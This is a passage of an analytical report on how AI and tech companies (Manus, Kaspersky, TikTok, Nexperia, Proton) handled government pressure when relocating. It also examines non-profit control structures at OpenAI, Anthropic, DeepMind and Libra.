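Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces the product Manus to engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company formed in April 2022. A Singapore company followed around 2023. After Manus launched in March 2025, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it.

In mid-2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. US rules largely bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI, and the Treasury had reportedly looked into Benchmark's investment in Manus. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that this scrutiny may have prompted the move, and that a Singaporean company could also hope for easier access to Nvidia's processors.

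On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company. Most press reports put the price at about $2 billion, though neither side published a figure. Meta promised there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership". According to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), Meta had already completed the purchase when China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would check the deal against rules on export control, technology transfer and outbound investment.

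Two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, were based in Singapore. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned them to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, citing the Financial Times. Nobody charged them with an offence.

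Chambers cites a Wall Street Journal report that this was official guidance, not a formal exit ban. The distinction may have mattered little to the founders, since the same officials were deciding what to do about their company. The commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

On 27 April the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Its one-line announcement gave no reasons. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

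#### The legal grounds

Although the deal was, on its face, an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, Chinese law lets the government review foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. This includes purchases that give a foreign investor actual control of a business in important information technology. If the government prohibits a deal that has already closed, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The parties cannot appeal to another part of the government or to a court.

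The NDRC prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" without mentioning any company's shares. Chambers infers that the NDRC treated the product, the team and the earlier move to Singapore as one continuous matter that began in China. This is plausible, but the NDRC has not published its reasoning.

Export control law would have been a weaker basis for the order. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) points out that China's list of controlled technologies had no specific entry for large language models or AI agents, and that export law gave the government no power to unwind a completed deal. The law firm concludes that China now looks at where a technology came from, regardless of where the company is now based.

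The case may not go that far. Morgan Lewis writes that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company, but The Straits Times reported in March that Beijing Butterfly Effect was still registered in China. According to Chambers, Xiao owned 28% of it in early 2025. China may therefore have been able to cite a Chinese company as well as the technology's origin. A business with no affiliate left in China would have had a better argument that the purchase was not an investment there.

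China also had ways to enforce the order. Morgan Lewis lists founders' families, remaining staff and data, and the buyer's own Chinese business as possible sources of pressure. Meta received about $18 billion in revenue from advertisers based in mainland China in 2024, although its social networks are blocked there. It made no public legal challenge to the order.

#### The separation and the present owners

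Undoing Meta's Manus deal took about four months. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for company projects, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Meta had already paid earlier investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, so the founders tried to raise about $1 billion to help buy the company back.

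On 11 August Manus told users that it would soon be independent again. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that the company also said it had to delete some data users had created since the Meta purchase. Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September.

The exact ownership of Manus is not public. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, described a plan in August for a buyback at about $2 billion. Tencent would become the largest shareholder without a majority, and Benchmark would leave. In October the company raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Existing investors Tencent, HSG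 and ZhenFund also took part. All five investors have strong roots in China.

China did not force Manus to move back. A December 2026 article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, reports that the company still has more than 100 employees in Singapore and has kept its presence in Japan and San Francisco. The authorities have lifted the founders' travel restrictions. But Manus is now recruiting in Beijing and developing a product for the Chinese market, which it had previously left. So China tolerated the foreign headquarters, at least in the end, but prevented an American company from owning the business.

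#### The Chinese rules that followed

The government then issued a broader regulation on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026), the regulation expressly covers offshore restructurings of the kind some practitioners call a "Singapore Wash", as well as technology transfers through licences or staff.

Chambers' *Quick Review on the State Council's New Outbound Investment Regulation* explains that Article 13 of the regulation prohibits companies from transferring restricted technology by sending technical personnel abroad. A Chinese developer can therefore break the rules by moving engineers who know how a controlled system works, even if it sends no files. Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* lists the penalties, which include orders to unwind an investment, fines of up to 1% of its value,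 and one- to three-year bans on investing abroad.

The regulation also creates a security review for outbound investment. Mayer Brown (2026) noted in June that the government had yet to set the review's scope, procedure and thresholds. The firm warned that a deal might fall under the regulation if the founders have to spend time in China, even temporarily.

China's securities regulator is also putting pressure on Chinese companies with offshore parents. It began blocking some of their foreign listings in January, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures*. StepFun, a Chinese developer of large language models, decided to unwind its offshore structure to preserve its chance of a listing, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.

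In October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list, which would fill the gap Morgan Lewis identified. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would require developers to obtain a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of models above certain thresholds, including 10^26 training operations and 2 trillion parameters. Exporting some agent technologies would also require a licence. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies, including a change that gives a foreign entity control of technology in China.

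The draft is narrower on remote access than the American order of June 2026. The commerce ministry said that using a restricted model through an app or an online interface would not count as an export, but deploying the model on infrastructure abroad would. Technology already in the public domain, such as open-source models, would be exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore serve foreign customers from China without a licence, but would generally need one to take its best closed model to Singapore.

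### Kaspersky, TikTok and American distrust

A company that has left its home state also has to convince other governments that it really has. According to Morgan Lewis, if China unwinds a foreign deal involving a company of Chinese origin, the US government can treat this as evidence that the company was under Chinese control all along. Kaspersky and TikTok did much more than change their addresses to deal with such suspicions, but neither persuaded the US government.

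#### Kaspersky's data centres in Zurich

Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company founded in Moscow in 1997, has a British holding company. In 2017 the US government ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software because of concerns about the Russian government's influence.

Kaspersky responded with its Global Transparency Initiative. In November 2018 it began moving the processing of European users' suspicious files to data centres in Zurich, and by late 2020 it had done the same for users in the United States, Canada and several Asian countries. It also opened transparency centres, the first in Zurich, where governments and business customers could inspect its source code, software updates and detection rules. Outside auditors checked parts of its development process.

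These measures had practical value because an inspector could look for a back door in the code. But antivirus software needs deep access to a computer and receives frequent updates. An inspector who approves one version cannot guarantee that the next will be safe.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States. The department said that the Russian government had jurisdiction over the company and could demand its cooperation. It also said that the software gave Kaspersky access to sensitive data on customers' computers, and that the company could use updates to install malicious code or could withhold updates that customers needed. The department was also concerned that other companies built the software into their own products, sometimes without their customers knowing.

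The department concluded that only a complete ban would address these risks. Moving data to Zurich changed only where it was stored, while Kaspersky's senior managers and many of its engineers remained in Russia. The department was concerned about what the Russian government could make those people do, and did not rely on proof that they had already sabotaged a product.

Kaspersky said the decision reflected the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns, and that the department had ignored its offer to let a trusted third party verify its products. Its complaint about the standard is fair, because a company cannot prove that its home government will never give it a secret order. But the department had a reasonable answer, since a malicious update might do its damage before anyone detected it. Kaspersky began closing its American business in July 2024, though it still sells in many other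 countries.

#### TikTok's attempts to separate

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has a parent company in the Cayman Islands, a Chinese founder and important operations in China. TikTok set up its international headquarters in Singapore, and its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, is Singaporean.

TikTok says it spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas, under which it created a separate American subsidiary to control US users' data. It stored the data with Oracle, an American cloud company, which would also inspect the app's code. TikTok offered to make these safeguards binding in an agreement with the US government, but officials rejected the offer. They thought that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, would stay too involved in the American business and that they could not reliably monitor its compliance.

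In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. The law names both companies, but it also covers certain apps from other companies if a person or company based in a "foreign adversary" country, such as China or Russia, directs the business or if such people or companies own at least 20% of it. A company that moved its headquarters out of one of these countries might therefore still be covered.

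The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok in January 2025. It accepted the government's strong interest in keeping the data of about 170 million American users from China. Chinese laws could require ByteDance to help with intelligence work, and its American app relied on an algorithm developed and maintained in China. The Court deferred to the government's judgment that China might use its control over ByteDance, although the government had not shown that China had already done so through TikTok.

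TikTok argued that its proposed agreement would have addressed the risk while restricting speech less. The Court answered that, for a law of this kind, the government did not have to choose the least restrictive solution. It based its decision on the data risk and did not decide whether the government's fear of Chinese influence over the videos people saw would have justified the law.

The Court also kept its ruling narrow. It stressed TikTok's size, the sensitivity of the data and the company's exposure to a foreign adversary, and said a law aimed at another company would need its own assessment.

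President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while he looked for a deal. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over much of TikTok's American business. American investors hold a majority, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the law's limit. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, each hold 15%. The venture is responsible for US user data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm, which it retrains on American data.

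The split is still incomplete because ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the joint venture and keeps control of American advertising and online shopping. Critics have questioned whether the arrangement meets the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm, but the president formally declared it a qualified sale.

China also had influence over the outcome. It added algorithms to its export control list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ByteDance might therefore have needed China's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm, the part that mattered most to a buyer. The Singapore headquarters and Oracle servers had not satisfied the United States, which accepted the new arrangement after ByteDance had given up control of the data and most of its ownership.

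### Nexperia, Proton and their host states

#### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics companies buy in enormous quantities. The Chinese company Wingtech took it over between 2018 and 2020, and the Dutch government did not stop the deal.

American policy later made Nexperia's Chinese ownership a problem. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its export blacklist, the Entity List. In June 2025 American officials told their Dutch counterparts that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid similar restrictions, according to documents that a Dutch court later released. On 29 September the US extended the blacklist to any company at least half-owned by a listed one, and so to Nexperia.

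The Dutch economy minister intervened the next day under the 1952 Goods Availability Act. For up to a year, Nexperia would need his permission to move assets, technology or operations, or make certain other important decisions. The government cited serious failings in the company's management and said it feared losing production and know-how that Europe would need in an emergency. It denied acting because of American pressure.

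Other Nexperia executives had also gone to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that deals with disputes inside companies. In early October the court suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. Nexperia had placed large orders with another chip company Zhang controlled, and the court found reasons to doubt that he had handled this conflict of interest properly.

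China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting their products. Nexperia makes many of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain but sends about 70% of its European output to China for packaging and testing. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production at several plants.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

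The company remained split after this. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its factory in Dongguan, and the Chinese business had told its employees to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended while it took place.

The Dutch government had tolerated Wingtech's ownership of Nexperia for years and stepped in when it thought important technology might leave. It could control the head office but had no substitute for the factories in China.

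#### Proton

Proton, best known for its encrypted email service, was founded in Geneva in 2014 and uses Swiss privacy law as a selling point. In 2024 it made the non-profit Proton Foundation its main shareholder to keep the company true to its purpose and protect it from a takeover. Because the foundation is also Swiss, it does not protect Proton from Swiss law.

The Swiss authorities had already made Proton collect information about a user in 2021, when they ordered it to record the IP address of a French climate activist after a request from the French authorities. Proton's encryption protected the contents of the activist's messages. Later that year a Swiss court ruled that email services like Proton's did not have to meet the heavier surveillance duties of telecommunications companies.

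In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed rules that would have extended surveillance duties to many more online services. Services with at least 5,000 users would have had to identify them, and the largest would have had to keep certain data about their users' communications for six months. The government said it wanted to define providers' duties more clearly and was not weakening end-to-end encryption. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, said the company would leave Switzerland if the rules took effect.

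In July 2025, before the final decision, Proton announced that it would move most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland because of the legal uncertainty. It began by putting the servers for Lumo, its new AI assistant, in Germany, and was also developing facilities in Norway. After strong criticism from political parties and businesses, the Swiss justice ministry agreed to rework its proposal.

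Proton's company, foundation and management stayed in Switzerland, so it remains subject to Swiss orders for data it can access from there. Its new servers also come under German and Norwegian law. The company gained the ability to move the rest of its business more quickly if Switzerland adopted rules Proton could not accept. The threat of leaving may have helped change the government's mind, although Proton was only one of many critics.

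### Where the parts were when pressure came

| Company and date of pressure | Founders and managers | Staff | Code and technology | Owners | Important suppliers or market access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2026 | Based in Singapore, but two founders were in Beijing | Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco | Early work in Beijing, later operations in Singapore | Meta | Western AI models |
| Kaspersky, 2024 | Mainly Russia | Many engineers in Russia, with offices worldwide | Development largely in Russia, and some user data in Zurich | Eugene Kaspersky and other shareholders, through a British holding company | Access to American customers |
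| TikTok, 2024 and 2025 | Singapore, with ByteDance managers in China | United States, Singapore, China and elsewhere | Algorithm from China, and US data with Oracle | ByteDance, which had international investors | American app stores and hosting |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Dutch headquarters with a Chinese chief executive | Europe and Asia | Wafer production mainly in Germany and Britain | Wingtech | Packaging and testing in China |
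| Proton, 2025 | Geneva | Switzerland and other countries | Servers mainly in Switzerland | Mainly a Swiss foundation | Customers in many countries |

Governments put pressure on whichever parts of these companies they could reach. Two of Manus's founders were in Beijing, and China could stop exports from Nexperia's factories in Dongguan. The United States could not give orders to Kaspersky's engineers in Moscow, but it could bar the company from the American market.

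Where employees were located did not alone decide the outcome. Manus had moved nearly all its employees and still lost its buyer. TikTok's thousands of American employees did not reassure the US government while ByteDance controlled the algorithm. Proton had the most freedom of the five companies because it did not depend on a foreign owner and had time to build new capacity before the rules changed.

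Five well-known disputes are useful for showing what governments examine once they become concerned, but they can't show how often moves fail, because companies that relocate without trouble rarely make the news.

### What carries over to an American developer

The US government would have at least as strong a connection to a departing frontier developer as China had to Manus. American export law already covers models trained in the United States, whereas China's rules did not clearly cover Manus's technology. A frontier developer also matters more to its home country than a company like Manus, which builds agents on other companies' models.

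However, China intervened when an American company bought Manus, several months after Manus moved to Singapore. The closest equivalent for an American developer would be moving to Ireland and then selling itself to a Chinese company. The United States would almost certainly try to stop that sale. The Manus case is weaker evidence that the United States would stop a move to Ireland in which the same American shareholders kept control.

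American founders would also have more protection. The US government has no general power to order executives to stay in the country while it reviews a deal. Since 1958, the Supreme Court has recognised the freedom to travel abroad as part of the liberty the Constitution protects. A court can still take the passport of someone facing criminal charges, and in 1981 the Supreme Court let the government revoke a former CIA officer's passport on national security grounds. But officials would need a legal basis that the founders could challenge.

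Meta had no right to appeal against China's decision and received no published reasons. TikTok, by contrast, could read Congress's reasons and take its case to the Supreme Court, as Chambers points out. An American developer could do the same, and would probably have stronger constitutional arguments because no foreign adversary would control it. The California judgment in Anthropic's favour shows that such arguments can succeed.

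A company with the right to sue may still lose, or may be unable to wait long enough to win. TikTok sued and lost, even though the government relied mainly on a prediction about what China might do.

The American decisions on Kaspersky and TikTok are also relevant to European governments that worry about dependence on the United States. The EU does not treat the US as a foreign adversary, so it has less reason to ban an American developer. But European officials could ask the same questions about a developer that had moved to Dublin: who can change the model, who can cut off access to it, and which government can give those people orders. If engineers in San Francisco still controlled the model and access to it, an Irish parent company and local data storage would do little to reassure those officials.

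The Netherlands tried to protect Nexperia's technology from its Chinese owner, but it could not replace the factories in Dongguan. Similarly, Ireland might be willing to protect a developer's management from American pressure, but it could not replace the American chips and cloud services on which the developer would still depend.

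## Putting a non-profit or foundation in control

A developer can also stay in its current country and give a non-profit control over the company, as Proton did when it made a Swiss foundation its main shareholder. A non-profit has no owners who can claim its profits, so it can turn down money that ordinary investors would want. This can protect the developer well from its investors. However, the non-profit is subject to the law of the country where it is based, and the company remains subject to every law that applied before, so the arrangement usually does little to protect the developer from a government.

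### Five forms of control

The simplest method is for the non-profit to own enough voting shares to win shareholder votes. Buying that many shares in a large developer is expensive. Half of Anthropic, for example, would have cost about $750 billion at the offer price. The company could also dilute the holding later by issuing new shares. Developers have therefore created special shares that carry no claim on profits but can let the non-profit appoint directors or veto particular acts, such as a merger.

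A non-profit can also own the model weights and license them to the company. Or it can rely solely on a contract in which the company promises, for example, to let an outside committee approve each release. The table assumes the company is a Delaware corporation.

| Form of control | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it | If the company refuses | If a government objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | The non-profit, as a shareholder | Directors and shareholders, who can also dilute it | The non-profit votes out directors or sues | The government may be able to freeze the shares or force a sale |
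| Right to appoint directors | The holder of the special share | Directors and shareholders, normally with the holder's consent | A court decides who the lawful directors are | The new directors must obey the same laws as the old ones |
| Veto over stated acts | The holder of the veto | Directors and shareholders, normally with the holder's consent | A court can block the act, or sometimes undo it | A veto is no defence against a legal order |
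| Ownership of weights | The owner, under the licence and intellectual property law | The owner and the company, by agreement | The owner ends the licence and sues, but the company may still have the files | Export law applies to the weights whoever owns them |
| Contract only | The parties, and anyone else the contract gives rights to | The parties, by agreement | A court can award damages or order the company to perform | A court will not usually order a company to break the law |

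The right to appoint directors gives a non-profit only indirect control over a company. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they can't simply take instructions from whoever appointed them. If the non-profit dislikes a decision, it may have to replace the directors and wait for the new ones to reverse it. A veto works faster, but it covers only specified acts, and the non-profit can't use it to make the company act.

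Owning the weights gives a non-profit leverage over the company only if it can stop the company from using them. The licence must also cover later models, or the company can avoid the non-profit's control by training a replacement. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, once had a limited version of this arrangement. The non-profit was to govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), issued by a coalition of critics, both protections disappeared when OpenAI reorganised.

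The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows that a contract may not protect a company's mission from its owner. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board responsibility for its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by divesting pension fund holdings in Unilever, worth almost $1 billion in total according to Fortune (2026). Unilever, as the owner, then sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, and in 2022 a federal judge refused to block the sale.

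All five forms depend on a non-profit that is willing to use its rights. If the directors of an American charity do nothing, a state attorney general can usually take the charity to court. The shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors ignore its stated purpose, but in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. People who own no shares cannot bring such a case, even if the company's models have harmed them.

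### Investors and governments

Investors get most of their power from the company's own rules. Its charter sets how many votes their shares carry, so it can limit those votes or remove them. Even then, investors can refuse to provide more money.

A government's power over a company does not come from the company's charter. The Commerce Department could have sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic no matter who appointed the company's directors. A non-profit could encourage the company to challenge such an order in court, or refuse to approve a sale to a buyer the government preferred, but it could not give the company permission to disobey.

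A non-profit can increase a developer's exposure, because governments supervise charities and can threaten their tax exemptions. A foreign non-profit that kept a copy of the weights abroad would offer some protection, but it would need its own chips and engineers to run the model.

### The OpenAI Foundation

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its full legal control of the business to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, other investors and staff with valuable shares campaigned to reverse the decision, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

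An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But it shows that investors and employees can, without going to court, overturn a decision that a non-profit had the legal right to make.

#### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for about a year, and OpenAI changed it during their review. On 28 October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and also received about 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion.

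The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The Foundation's main powers come from special Class N shares:

- It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or its main assets, or create most kinds of new shares with votes for directors.
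- The company also needs its approval to change the charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the Class N shares.

The charter separately requires the directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an approval right over safety matters.

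OpenAI thus combines a right of appointment, a veto and a contract, but each has gaps. Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the other votes, so this is a weak threat for now. A larger gap is that the Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares, and with them the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

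The rule that only the mission counts also applies only to safety and security issues. The critics regret that it does not clearly cover lobbying, for instance. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover a decision to move abroad. That might depend on whether the directors' reason for moving was to avoid an unsafe government demand or to pay less tax.

#### What the attorneys general can enforce

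In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain argues that the two attorneys general could act if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But they would have to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, and a court might hesitate to second-guess a technical judgement about a model.

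The agreement with California makes supervision easier. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a plan at the Foundation's expense. A court in San Francisco hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

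Attorney General Bonta announced that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement he signed is weaker, because it makes keeping the Foundation's and the company's headquarters in California subject to the Foundation's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before approving a move of either headquarters out of the state, but the agreement does not give the attorney general an express veto.

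OpenAI could therefore argue that moving its headquarters to Dublin served its mission. Bonta could challenge that claim in court, and the notice period would give him time to prepare. The headquarters clause does not prevent OpenAI from training models abroad. It also does not cover the company's country of incorporation, although moving its incorporation to another country could require the Foundation's approval if the move changed the charter in a way that harmed the Class N shares.

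Moving the Foundation would not necessarily end California's supervision either, because the state's charity law also covers non-profits based elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California. So the agreement gives the two states more influence over OpenAI but does not protect the company from the federal government.

#### The first year

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who is not on the company's board. His appointment meets the terms, but the nine shared directors will rarely want to overrule their own decisions.

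Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the terms are stronger than earlier proposals, but worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI's internal safety policy still lets Altman or someone he designates make the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in against a decision the company has already made.

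The Foundation's own finances may also influence it. At the end of 2025, its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Part of that value is a right to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. The concern is reasonable, although the Foundation's $140 billion in existing shares would give it a financial interest in the company's growth anyway.

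### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI before the events of 2023, has never had a non-profit parent. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

The Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, currently four of seven. The stock carries no right to profits and no vote on most other shareholder matters. In the prospectus, Anthropic says the Trust's purpose is to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly.

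The Trust does not manage the company. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the Trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. But a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the Trust could choose four directors willing to do so. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the company to leave decisions about dangerous releases to the board.

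#### The founders' share

The prospectus describes a separate source of power for the seven co-founders. Their company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share's votes, according to Financial Express. The share keeps 50.1% of the votes on those matters even if Anthropic issues more stock.

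Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders on those matters or choose most of the board. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the arrangement could make an unwanted takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Amazon and Google have invested large sums, but their shares are non-voting.

The structure protects the Trust less well from Anthropic's own people. Before the prospectus appeared, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It defended this as a safeguard in case the Trust, which it regarded as an experiment, failed.

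The prospectus addresses part of that criticism. Zvi reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters, and each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. On this reading, outside investors are a much smaller threat to the Trust than they seemed in 2023, but the founders and employees it is supposed to oversee could still overrule it if they agreed.

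Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the company's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Staggered terms would slow an outsider's attempt to take over the board. If someone else obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

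Anthropic's trustees have no known agreement with an attorney general like the one OpenAI signed. Under the 2023 design, the Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, meaning that it exists to pursue an aim and has no named beneficiaries. Anthropic and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce it. State officials therefore have less influence than they have over OpenAI, but no public authority has an established role if the trustees neglect their job.

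The disputes of 2026 had little to do with any of these powers. The Trust could have replaced directors who gave in to the Pentagon, but it couldn't make the department buy Claude or let foreigners use Fable 5 while the Commerce Department's order was in force. Anthropic's structure may make it easier for executives to accept a costly fight with a government, because shareholders cannot readily remove them for it. This indirect protection is useful, and moving the company's parent to Dublin would not change it.

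### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to gain independence after selling itself to Google in 2014. As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a separate agreement would give such a board control of any AGI DeepMind created. Neither company published the agreement, and outsiders never learned who was on the board or what it decided.

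DeepMind's leaders then negotiated with Google for years over greater autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other options, a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they believed no single company should control powerful AI. *Supremacy* (2024), by the journalist Parmy Olson, describes a plan for a "global interest company". It would have been a British company limited by guarantee, a form that has members but no shareholders and is common among charities.

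Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told their staff in April 2021. DeepMind had little leverage because Google owned it and paid for its research. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and a Google company wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Its founders could have resigned, but they would have had to leave the technology and computers behind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

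The negotiations were private, so it is unclear how close the two sides came to a deal. But a company that has already sold all its shares has to ask the new owner for its independence. Anthropic created its Trust while its founders could still set terms for investors, and OpenAI's non-profit had controlled the business from the start.

### Libra and its Geneva association

Facebook tried to share control of its digital currency, Libra, with other companies from the start. When it announced Libra in June 2019, it said a Geneva-based association of companies would run it. The association had 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber, and planned to grow to about 100. Facebook would have the same vote as any other member, although it had designed the system and its billions of users were the main reason to expect success.

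Governments feared that Libra could weaken their control of money and help criminals move funds. France's finance minister said he could not allow it to develop in Europe. In October 2019 two American senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that members of the Libra association could expect close scrutiny of all their payment activities, including those unrelated to Libra. The three companies left within days, and only 21 members signed the association's charter later that month.

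The association tried to satisfy its critics. It dropped its original plan for a currency based on a basket of national ones, applied for a Swiss payment licence in 2020 and changed its name to Diem. In May 2021 it withdrew the Swiss application and said it would move its main operations to the United States, where a California bank, Silvergate, would issue a digital dollar.

Moving closer to the American regulators did not win their support. In January 2022 Diem sold its technology and other assets to Silvergate for about $182 million. No American agency had published a formal ban, but Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made it clear that the project could not go ahead.

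An AI association with a similar membership would have the same weakness. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft each had one vote in a Geneva association that controlled a model, the American government could pressure each company through its other business. Money is a special case because states guard their control of it and payment firms need licences, but governments also treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and the large cloud companies depend on the state for contracts and export permission.

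### A Swiss foundation and a Delaware company

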